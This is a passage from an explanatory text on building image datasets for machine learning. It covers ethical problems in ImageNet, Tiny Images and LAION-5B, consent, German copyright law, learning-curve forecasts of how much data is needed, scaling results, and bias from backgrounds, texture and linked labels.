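The full ImageNet had 2,832 synsets for kinds of people, which held about 8% of its pictures. These synsets came from WordNet, whose compilers had included insults because they are English nouns. In 2009 ImageNet's builders removed the synsets that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but WordNet had not marked many of the offensive ones.

*Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, reported that ImageNet still labelled a child in sunglasses a "failure" and a "loser", and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload a photograph of themselves and see how the model classified them.

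Crawford and Paglen objected mainly to the assumption, behind labels such as "kleptomaniac" or "debtor", that a photograph can show a person's character or circumstances. They compared this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors. In their view, deleting the most insulting labels would not solve the problem. A critical reply, *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020), faults them for treating all training sets alike, though the sets they exhibited differ in purpose, copyright and consent.

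ImageNet's team had started its own review a year before the essay appeared, and in January 2019 it disabled downloads of all but the 1,000 competition categories. For the review, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (*Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019) asked twelve graduate students to flag every synset that was offensive in itself or could offend when misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593, of which 438 were offensive and 1,155 sensitive (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

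Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended against training on any that averaged below 4. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "bookworm" 3.77, while "skier" passed with 4.50.

| Result of the review | Synsets | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Neither, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
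| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

Categories that are hard to show visually had still filled up with pictures, because search engines return the most distinctive images. For "Bahamian" they returned mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and the workers who checked the pictures agreed that these matched the label. A model trained on them would learn to recognise the costume.

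A network can classify pictures accurately even when they don't show what their label means. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the person synsets, and it got 89% of the pictures right for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, although many of those pictures showed ancient objects and no person. The ratings of how easily people can imagine a category can also mislead. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

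In March 2021 the team removed the first two groups. ImageNet (2021) reports 2,702 deleted synsets, but the total fell from 21,841 to 19,167, a difference of 2,674, which matches the table. The 1,000 competition categories did not change. Only three of them are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removal as a first step. Five years later, Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories still in the dataset, because they also appeared under other labels. The surviving categories included "stranger", which depends on who is looking, and "rapper", which contained only pictures of Black men.

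The two sides are closer than they appear. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that a "safe" label may still be impossible or unethical to infer from a picture. Crawford and Paglen's objection seems right for "daughter" and "stranger" but much weaker for "skier", since skis are visible. VOC and COCO avoided most of this problem by having one category for all people.

The cleaned version was also little used. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular software library, all trained on the full ImageNet. Only one was trained on the cleaned version, although 20 were newer than that version. Most of the others were trained on the 2011 release or on versions that Google and Microsoft kept internally.

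### Blurring faces

Removing person categories doesn't protect people who appear in pictures of other things, such as a barber's chair or a husky. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) looked for faces in all 1,431,093 pictures from ILSVRC. Amazon's face detector drew the first boxes around faces, and crowd workers corrected them because the detector mistook many animals for people. In 50 pictures of gorillas, it reported 32 human faces that weren't there, and the workers' corrections reduced this to 7.

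"A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet" found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the pictures it examined. The share of pictures with faces varied by category, from 0.1% for the rock beauty, a tropical fish, to 97.5% for bridegrooms.

The researchers then trained 15 networks on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces and on copies with a grey rectangle over each face. They tested each network on the same kind of pictures it was trained on. Average top-5 accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points with blurring and 0.7 with rectangles. If the whole loss from blurring came from the 17% of pictures with faces, accuracy on those fell by about 2.4 points.

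The loss was much larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, but hardly any pictures of either breed contain people. The two breeds look so alike that a network labels them almost arbitrarily, and retraining on the blurred pictures happened to reverse which label it favoured.

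Pretraining on blurred pictures worked about as well as pretraining on the originals. After fine-tuning on VOC, a detector had a mean AP of 79.3 with blurring and 79.4 without, and it was no worse at detecting people. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a task that depends on faces, such as telling whether someone is smiling, but the evidence for that is weaker. With blurred pretraining, AlexNet's score fell from 55.5 to 50.7, while ResNet-50's rose from 42.8 to 50.9.

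This is a small loss in exchange for some privacy, but blurring does not guarantee it. Clothes, height and surroundings can still reveal who someone is. The original pictures also remain in circulation. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, the team planned in 2021 to replace them with the blurred version, but in 2024 Luccioni and Crawford found both versions on ImageNet's website.

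### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Tiny Images also took its categories from WordNet, and its makers never had people check the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane found thousands of pictures labelled with racist and misogynistic slurs. After the news site The Register asked about the findings in the summer of 2020, the makers withdrew the dataset, apologised and asked everyone to delete their copies.

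Tiny Images' makers could have deleted the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team did, but that would have left offensive pictures under harmless labels. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they wrote that even inspection by hand could not guarantee finding those pictures. People often can't tell what a picture of 32 by 32 pixels shows. The amount of labour was not the obstacle, since looking once at all 80 million pictures, at one second each, would take about 22,000 hours, less than a third of the work that went into COCO.

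CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from Tiny Images, stayed in use. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 for their study of blurred faces.

### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material among LAION-5B's 5.85 billion image-text pairs (*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). Without viewing the material, they compared the dataset with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes, or file codes, for known illegal pictures. They reported the matches to the organisations.

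The filters LAION ran before release had missed these links. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report, but complained that it had first heard of the findings from the press, one day earlier. It then checked its pairs against more than 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 the Stanford researchers had reported. LAION (2024) thinks many of the links were already dead.

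The 2,236 links amount to about one in 2.6 million. Someone who inspected 10,000 random pairs would have had a 0.4% chance of finding even one, so spot checks are not a reliable way to find them. Builders need to compare a web collection with the hash lists before they release it, as both LAION and the Stanford researchers now recommend. The lists cover only known material, so LAION's description of 2,236 as an upper bound holds for pictures on the lists but not for illegal pictures that nobody has reported.

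In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. It also left out links to private pictures of children that Human Rights Watch had reported. People who hold the old version can compare the two and delete the pairs missing from the new one. LAION removed tens of millions of harmless pairs as well, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal. But nobody can make the owners of old copies delete anything, and models trained on the original still exist.

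### A dataset built with consent

Sony AI took another approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), a conversation with the project's leader, calls it the first public, globally diverse, consent-based set of human pictures for measuring bias across many vision tasks. It has over 10,000 pictures of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Participants received detailed information about the project and its possible risks before agreeing, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that Sony paid them and that they can have their pictures removed later.

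The work took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), a press summary in Japanese, reports that the researchers found it difficult and expensive. FHIBE is big enough for its purpose, which Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes as testing whether models work equally well for different people, cameras and surroundings. It is far too small to replace the web as a source of training pictures, since ILSVRC's training set alone is more than 100 times as large.

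The right to withdraw also makes a benchmark's scores harder to compare over time. Participants appear in about five pictures each on average, so if 40 of them withdrew, the set would lose about 200 pictures, or 2% of its total. Scores from before and after would then come from slightly different sets of pictures. That seems acceptable for a test of this kind, provided the builders number each version and researchers state which one they used.

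### Copying photographs under German law

People in a photograph can object to its use on grounds of privacy, while the photographer's claim rests on copyright. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION after it downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check that the picture matched its text. LAION published only the link, but downloading a picture makes a copy, and he asked the courts to forbid that. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

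A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the city's higher regional court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. The higher court gave two reasons in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), each based on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns.

The general exception, section 44b, applies to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The court accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's opt-out. But it found that the notice on the website was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture, so the copying was lawful.

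Section 60d, the exception for scientific research, allows no opt-out, as heise online's *AI Training* explains. The court counted building the dataset as applied research. Companies can use the dataset too, but the judges thought this made no difference because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

The judgment is not final. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Urheberrecht* (2026) reported, and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Until then, a non-profit group in Germany has good grounds to copy public photographs for a research dataset, while a company has to check for machine-readable opt-outs first. The case concerns the copying needed to build a dataset, not whether training a model on the pictures is lawful or whether the people in them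 can object.

### The case for open datasets

Outsiders could examine ImageNet, Tiny Images and LAION-5B because their builders had published them. In Open Images, Google's public collection, Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children that had been used without anyone's consent. They suspect that JFT-300M, which Google has kept closed, has similar problems, but they can't check. Outsiders also can't verify how well Google's researchers removed harmful pictures from WebLI-100B. A rule that penalised companies only for datasets they published would give them a reason to keep their datasets secret.

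Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to study. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom had not consented. Crawford and Paglen point out that people had already downloaded such sets many times and built systems with them, and that these systems stayed in use after the withdrawals, when researchers could no longer trace their faults to the training data.

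But openness exposes the people in the pictures, since anyone who can audit a dataset can also search it for faces. Re-LAION-5B is a compromise, because users must give their affiliation and agree to use it for research before they can download it. Builders who withdraw a dataset could likewise keep a copy for approved auditors, although they could not keep illegal pictures even for that purpose.

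## Deciding how many training images are needed

Each extra image costs money to label and may show someone who never agreed to be in a dataset, so builders have good reason not to collect more than a model needs. They can estimate how many it needs from a learning curve, which shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows.

### The learning curve

To plot a learning curve, researchers train the same kind of model on random samples of increasing size, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pictures, and measure its error on the same validation set each time. Once the samples are large enough for the model to do better than guessing, the error usually follows a formula known as a power law with a floor:

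error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images and c is the floor, the error that remains however many images the builders add. Wrong labels in the validation set and a model that is too small both raise the floor. More data can reduce the rest of the error, a × n^(−b), where a sets how large it is and b sets how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose b is 0.3, the floor is 10%, and a model trained on 10,000 pictures has an error of 50%. Training on 100,000 pictures instead multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half, so the total error falls to about 30%.

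| Training pictures | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 points | 50% |
| 100,000 | 20 points | 30% |
| 1 million | 10 points | 20% |
| 10 million | 5 points | 15% |

The first 90,000 extra pictures lower the error by 20 points, while the last 9 million lower it by only 5. Adding pictures would never bring the error down to 8%. If the exponent b were 0.1, halving the part of the error above the floor would take about 1,000 times as many pictures.

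The value of 0.3 is realistic for ImageNet. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on samples of 1 to 800 images per category and searched for the best network size for each sample. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, error fell as the sample grew, with an exponent b of 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error. The best network size grew more slowly than the data, increasing about 3.7 times for ten times as many images.

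Hestness and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling and speech recognition too. Better network designs lowered the error curves but didn't make them steeper. Error didn't reach a floor on any of the real tasks, so these experiments don't show where ImageNet's floor is.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, offers one explanation for the slow decline. For a task made up of 1,000 equally common kinds of case, each of which a model masters after one example, the paper gives the unmastered share after n random examples as e^(−n/1,000), which is 37% after 1,000 examples and under 1% after 5,000. But if a few kinds are common and most are rare, as with hashtags, most new examples repeat kinds the model has already mastered, and the error falls as a power law.

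### Forecasting from a small sample

A builder can fit the formula to the errors measured on small samples and solve it for the number of pictures that would reach a target error E:

n = (a / (E − c))^(1/b)

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested such forecasts on datasets that included ImageNet and VOC. They pretended to have only part of each training set, fitted a curve to at most ten samples in most of their simulations, and compared its forecasts with the scores models reached when trained on more data. The power law's forecasts of accuracy were typically off by 24 percentage points when made from 10% of ImageNet, and by 5 points when made from 50%.

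A small error in predicting a model's accuracy can lead to a large error in estimating how many pictures it needs. Lucas and colleagues needed about 900,000 ImageNet pictures to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from samples of up to 600,000 pictures. At 900,000 pictures, the curves' accuracy predictions were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of pictures needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

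This happens because the learning curve is almost flat at that size. In the example above, the model needs 1 million pictures to reach an error of 20%. If the fitted curve is one percentage point too low, it reaches 20% at about 730,000 pictures, where the true error is still 21%. The builder would stop 270,000 pictures too early.

A curve that predicts accuracy well can still give a poor estimate of how many images to collect. When fitted to results from 10% of ImageNet, a curve based on the arctangent function gave accuracy predictions that were typically off by 3 points, the smallest error of the four curves. But its estimate for reaching the 67% target was about 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed.

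Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting images in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the real target, by a margin they chose using CIFAR-10. Starting from 10% of ImageNet, a builder who relied on the power law for a single round could end up with as little as 43% of the images needed. Five rounds raised this worst case to 85%, and adding the margin raised it to 107%. On VOC, five rounds were enough without the margin, and adding it meant collecting at least twice as many images as necessary.

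These forecasts also assume that the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones and that the model stays the same. A builder who switches to a pretrained model has to measure a new curve, though this may take very few labels. For chest X-rays, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that the slope of the curve at about 50 labelled examples correlated strongly with the model's eventual score. A hospital could use that slope to compare models early on, but the correlation alone isn't enough to work out exactly how many X-rays to label. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of the methods used in medicine, reports that extrapolating from pilot data varies in accuracy.

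### From a million pictures to billions

In 2017 researchers still pretrained most vision models on ImageNet's roughly one million competition pictures, although networks had become much larger and processors much more powerful since 2012. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Google researchers pretrained a network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures from JFT-300M, and on all 300 million, then fine-tuned it on COCO and VOC. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

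The detector scored 34.3 AP on COCO after pretraining on ImageNet, 36.7 after pretraining on JFT-300M, and 37.4 after pretraining on both. JFT-300M has more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet, with noisier labels, and using it added about 2 to 3 points. Larger networks gained more than smaller ones. About a fifth of the 8,000 COCO validation images had near copies in JFT-300M, but leaving out those validation images hardly changed the scores.

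Some of the gain with sample size probably came from longer training. The network went through each sample four times, so it processed 40 million pictures from the smallest sample and 1.2 billion from the full set, counting repeats. On the full set, its COCO score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four, although every picture after the first pass was a repeat.

A year later, Facebook's researchers extended the range to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. They pretrained networks to predict hashtags, froze them, and trained only a simple classifier on top for each test. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* also reports that accuracy rose by nearly the same amount each time the number of pictures grew by the same factor, and that larger networks gained more. The gains shrank between 1 and 3.5 billion pictures, even on tests where accuracy still had room to improve.

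The best network, pretrained on 940 million pictures and then fine-tuned, reached 85.4% on ImageNet. Without the Instagram pictures, accuracy had stopped improving at about 79.6%, even with larger networks. On COCO, the best detector improved only from 43.7 to 45.2 AP. The researchers also replaced some hashtags with random ones to test how much wrong labels matter at this scale. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This supports using cheap labels for pretraining, but random replacements are easier to average out than consistent mistakes, such as labelling every domestic ferret as a wild one.

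*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of training images, the size of the model and the amount of computation together. Vision transformers are networks that divide an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The models had between 5 million and 2 billion adjustable numbers, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 3 billion images.

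More data helps only if the model is large enough to use it. The smallest model did no better with 3 billion pictures than with 30 million. A much larger model trained on 30 million pictures never got below 27% error on an ImageNet test that gave it ten labelled examples per category, but it reached 19% when trained on more. The largest models were still improving between 1 and 3 billion pictures. However, *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025) found that larger models could do worse than smaller ones when pretrained on only 10,000 dental images.

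Zhai and colleagues' largest model reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The lowest error rate for each amount of computation followed a power law that levelled off above zero, as one would expect on a test with many wrong labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) later reported that performance still rose with scale in Google's model of that size.

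### A hundred billion image-text pairs

In most of these experiments, the larger datasets also came with more training. Wang and colleagues separated dataset size from the amount of training in their 2025 study of WebLI-100B. They trained models similar to CLIP on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest set was repeated 100 times, the middle one ten times, and the largest was used once. The table gives error rates for their largest model.

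| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in ImageNet pictures | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE picture | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Naming the object in Dollar Street pictures | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
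| Naming the object in GeoDE pictures | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-caption pairs made no statistically significant difference on established tests such as ImageNet and COCO. It did make a significant difference on tests of cultural diversity such as Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain pictures of everyday objects from many parts of the world. Performance also improved more for captions in less common languages than for those in common ones. Telugu, for instance, accounts for 0.036% of the web pages, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest set and 36 million in the largest. Training on the same 360,000 pairs 100 times would not give a model the new examples that the largest set contains.

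Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale is vital for inclusive models. The evidence is strong for rare languages and for guessing where a picture was taken, but weaker for recognising objects. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs reduced the error in naming objects by 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE. When the researchers built the models into PaliGemma, a multimodal language model, its average score on a range of tasks didn't consistently improve with more pairs.

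Later studies report steady gains from larger datasets, but the models given more data also trained for longer. *Aligning by Misaligning* (2025) describes CLIP models that made five passes over 100 million, 400 million or 1 billion image-text pairs from LAION. The right match came first in 31.5%, 35.2% and 38.9% of searches, respectively. The paper's own training method reached 40.8% with only 100 million pairs, a larger gain than CLIP got from ten times the data.

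*VIVAS* (2026) reports that a model's error did not level off early in training on 2.4 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which such models divide pictures and text. Error fell as computation increased, with an exponent of about 0.10 in one stage of training and 0.08 in the next, so ten times the computation cuts the error by roughly a fifth in the first of these stages and a sixth in the second. Because the curves plot error against computation, they don't show how many different pictures the model needed.

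### Training for COCO without ImageNet

Pretraining on ImageNet adds over a million pictures to a detector's training data, but is not always necessary. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained detectors on COCO from random starting values and compared them with detectors pretrained on ImageNet. After 180,000 training steps, a common length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 AP and the one without pretraining scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the detector without pretraining had caught up. They then repeated the comparison with fewer COCO pictures.

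| COCO training pictures | AP with ImageNet pretraining | AP without |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 or more COCO pictures, pretraining on ImageNet saved time but didn't improve the detector's final score. With only 10,000, detectors scored about 15 points lower than with the full set, whether or not they were pretrained, so ImageNet's pictures couldn't make up for the missing COCO ones. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that once a project has a reasonable amount of data, labelling more pictures for the task itself may be more useful than collecting more for pretraining.

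VOC has about 15,000 training pictures, but a detector trained on it without pretraining reached only 77.6 mean AP, against 82.7 with pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that VOC has too few objects and categories. The object counts support this, since VOC has only about 35,000 objects, or 2.3 per picture. That is fewer than the 70,000 or so in 10,000 COCO pictures, where pretraining made no difference, and more than the 25,000 or so in 3,500 COCO pictures, where it did. Builders of detection datasets should probably set targets for labelled objects as well as pictures.

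### Discarding redundant pictures

If most new pictures repeat what a model already knows, builders may be able to leave many of them out. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) ranked ImageNet's training pictures by how unusual they were. They used a network trained without labels to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then grouped similar pictures together. They counted a picture as easy if it was near the centre of a group and hard if it was far from every centre. The easiest pictures of black swans, for example, looked much alike. A model trained on the hardest 80% of ImageNet did about as well as one trained on all of it.

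Which pictures to keep depends on how many there are. In a simplified mathematical model and in tests on CIFAR-10, Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the hard examples worked better when data was plentiful, but keeping the easy ones worked better when it was scarce. A model trained on only a few pictures of dogs, for example, needs typical ones before unusual ones. Pretraining also reduces the number of pictures needed. When a vision transformer had been pretrained on the full ImageNet, fine-tuning it on a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures worked as well as fine-tuning it on all of them.

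In theory, discarding a larger share of the pictures as a collection grows could make the error fall exponentially with the number kept, much faster than a power law. But this requires a very accurate ranking. In the simplified model, even a modest ranking error meant that keeping less than about a quarter of a large collection brought no further benefit. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly reports that methods that score each example generally did badly when keeping 30% of the data or less, so they couldn't beat the power law in that range. Discarding a fifth of ImageNet is therefore realistic, but discarding nine-tenths of a dataset without pretraining is probably not.

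Discarding pictures also made the categories less balanced, and Sorscher and colleagues had to correct for this to keep accuracy up. The method saves training time and could save labelling work too, because the ranking needs no labels. But builders still have to collect the larger set first. They should also check the hardest pictures before training on them, since unusual pictures are probably mislabelled more often.

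## Deciding how varied the training images must be

A thousand more pictures of cows in green fields would do little to help a model recognise a cow on a beach. Dataset builders therefore have to decide which objects, settings and styles the pictures should cover, as well as how many to collect.

### Why training favours common cases

Training adjusts a model's numbers to make its average error on the training pictures as small as possible. If the pictures fall into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, that average is

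average error = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + p₃E₃ + …

where each p is a group's share of the training pictures and each E is the model's average error on that group. A group that makes up 1% of the pictures gets 1% of the weight. A group with no pictures gets no weight at all, so how the model treats it depends entirely on what it learned from the other groups.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of cows, 95% of them on grass and the rest on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 95% of them on sand and the rest on grass. The model can name the animal correctly 90% of the time from its shape alone, on either surface.

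The odds that the ground indicates the right animal are 19 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the shape, so a model that weighs both clues will rely on the ground whenever they conflict.

| Clues used | Error on usual ground (95% of pictures) | Error on unusual ground (5%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shape and ground | 0% | 100% | 5% |

Using the ground halves the average error, so the model learns to rely on the ground, even though it then mistakes every cow on sand for a camel. The model would still score 95% on a test set with the same mixture of pictures.

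The builder can prevent this by changing the mixture. If only 80% of the animals stood on their usual ground, the odds from the ground would fall to 4 to 1. The model would then follow the shape and misclassify 10% of each group. It switches to shape when the share falls below 90%, so the builder needs a little over 100 cows on sand per thousand rather than 500. Real networks weigh many more clues, but training also pushes them to use any clue that usually works.

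### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much networks rely on the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. They sorted pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

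Xiao and colleagues then pasted each object onto a background from another picture, of either the same class or a random one. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy shows how much a network depends on a matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes got 89.9% right with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, a difference the researchers couldn't explain.

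Adding more pictures of the same kind raised accuracy but left the gap about the same, even when the training set was 16 times as large as the smallest one. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. It also lowered accuracy on the original pictures, as you would expect from the example of the cows, because the network could no longer use the background as a clue, which usually works in those pictures.

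Backgrounds can help a model recognise objects, so builders shouldn't always try to make them uninformative. COCO's founders wanted models to use the surroundings to recognise small or half-hidden objects, and Xiao and colleagues found that their network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. It is sensible to include the range of backgrounds that will appear when the model is used.

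### Texture and shape

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) can also rely on texture, such as fur or feathers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22.1% of the time.

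Networks can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A network that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so couldn't relate distant parts of an object, still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70%. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. When they trained and tested the patch network on these pictures, its accuracy was only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time when tested on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

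The repainted pictures also helped with ordinary tasks. After training on both versions of ImageNet and fine-tuning on the original, ResNet-50 scored 75.1 on VOC detection, compared with 70.7 when trained on the original alone.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the explanation. They point out that the second object's texture also appeared in the background of the mixed pictures, which made it a stronger signal than the shape. The texture also carried over colour and small pieces of shape. People had answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

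Burgert and colleagues instead removed one clue at a time from ordinary pictures. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
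| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while shuffling images cut into 36 squares reduced it by almost three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the shape of an object's parts. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which may themselves reduce accuracy, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from the loss of shape.

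The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends more on small details than people do, and that changing the training reduces this dependence. The later study shows that better training methods can reduce it without new pictures. It also found that networks relied more on colour in medical pictures and on texture in satellite pictures, so builders shouldn't try to suppress texture in every dataset.

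### Links between labels

Labels can be linked to one another as well as to backgrounds. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reports that models predicting several related labels together amplify the gender bias in their training data.

Suppose 67 of 100 pictures of people cooking show women. In 70 of the pictures, a model can tell whether the person is a woman or a man, and it labels 47 women and 23 men correctly. In the other 30, the person is turned away. The model makes the fewest errors on these if it always answers "woman", which is right for 20 of them. It then labels 77 of the 100 people as women, ten more than there are.

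The paper proposes correcting this by constraining a model's predictions across a whole collection of images. Dataset builders can also weaken the link between women and cooking in the data by adding pictures of men cooking.

### More categories or more pictures of each

A dataset builder with a fixed budget can spread the pictures over many categories or collect more pictures of fewer categories. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) compared the two by pretraining AlexNet either on all 1,000 ImageNet categories with fewer pictures of each, or on fewer categories with 1,000 pictures of each. They fine-tuned it for detection on VOC and for naming scenes on the SUN dataset.

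| Pretraining pictures | VOC, fewer categories | VOC, all 1,000 | SUN, fewer categories | SUN, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 250,000 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 46.7 |
| 125,000 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 42.3 |

Halving the number of pictures lowered scores by about 2 to 5 points, while the choice between the two designs mostly changed them by 1 point or less. The exception was a 2.3-point gap on VOC with 250,000 pictures. Elsewhere the paper gives 54.6 instead of 52.5 for what appears to be the same network with 1,000 categories, and that higher score would remove the gap.

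Fine distinctions between categories also mattered little. When Huh and colleagues merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broad ones, the VOC score fell from 58.3 to 55.5, still far above the 41.3 of a network without pretraining. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* similarly compares pretraining on 30 million JFT-300M pictures using all 18,000 labels and using only the 941 that match ImageNet's. It concludes that the benefit of JFT-300M comes from more pictures, not more labels.

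Huh and colleagues also removed every ImageNet category that overlaps with VOC's classes, and the score fell only to 57.8. Pretraining on other objects can therefore teach a network most of what it needs before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then showed the network thousands of VOC pictures of the removed classes, so the result doesn't mean that a model can recognise objects it has never seen. Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and a larger network might benefit more from extra categories.

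With smaller budgets, 1,000 categories can be too many or too few. *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) reports that this number isn't the best choice for 50,000 or 100,000 pictures, and suggests choosing the number of categories K for N pictures with

K = √(xN)

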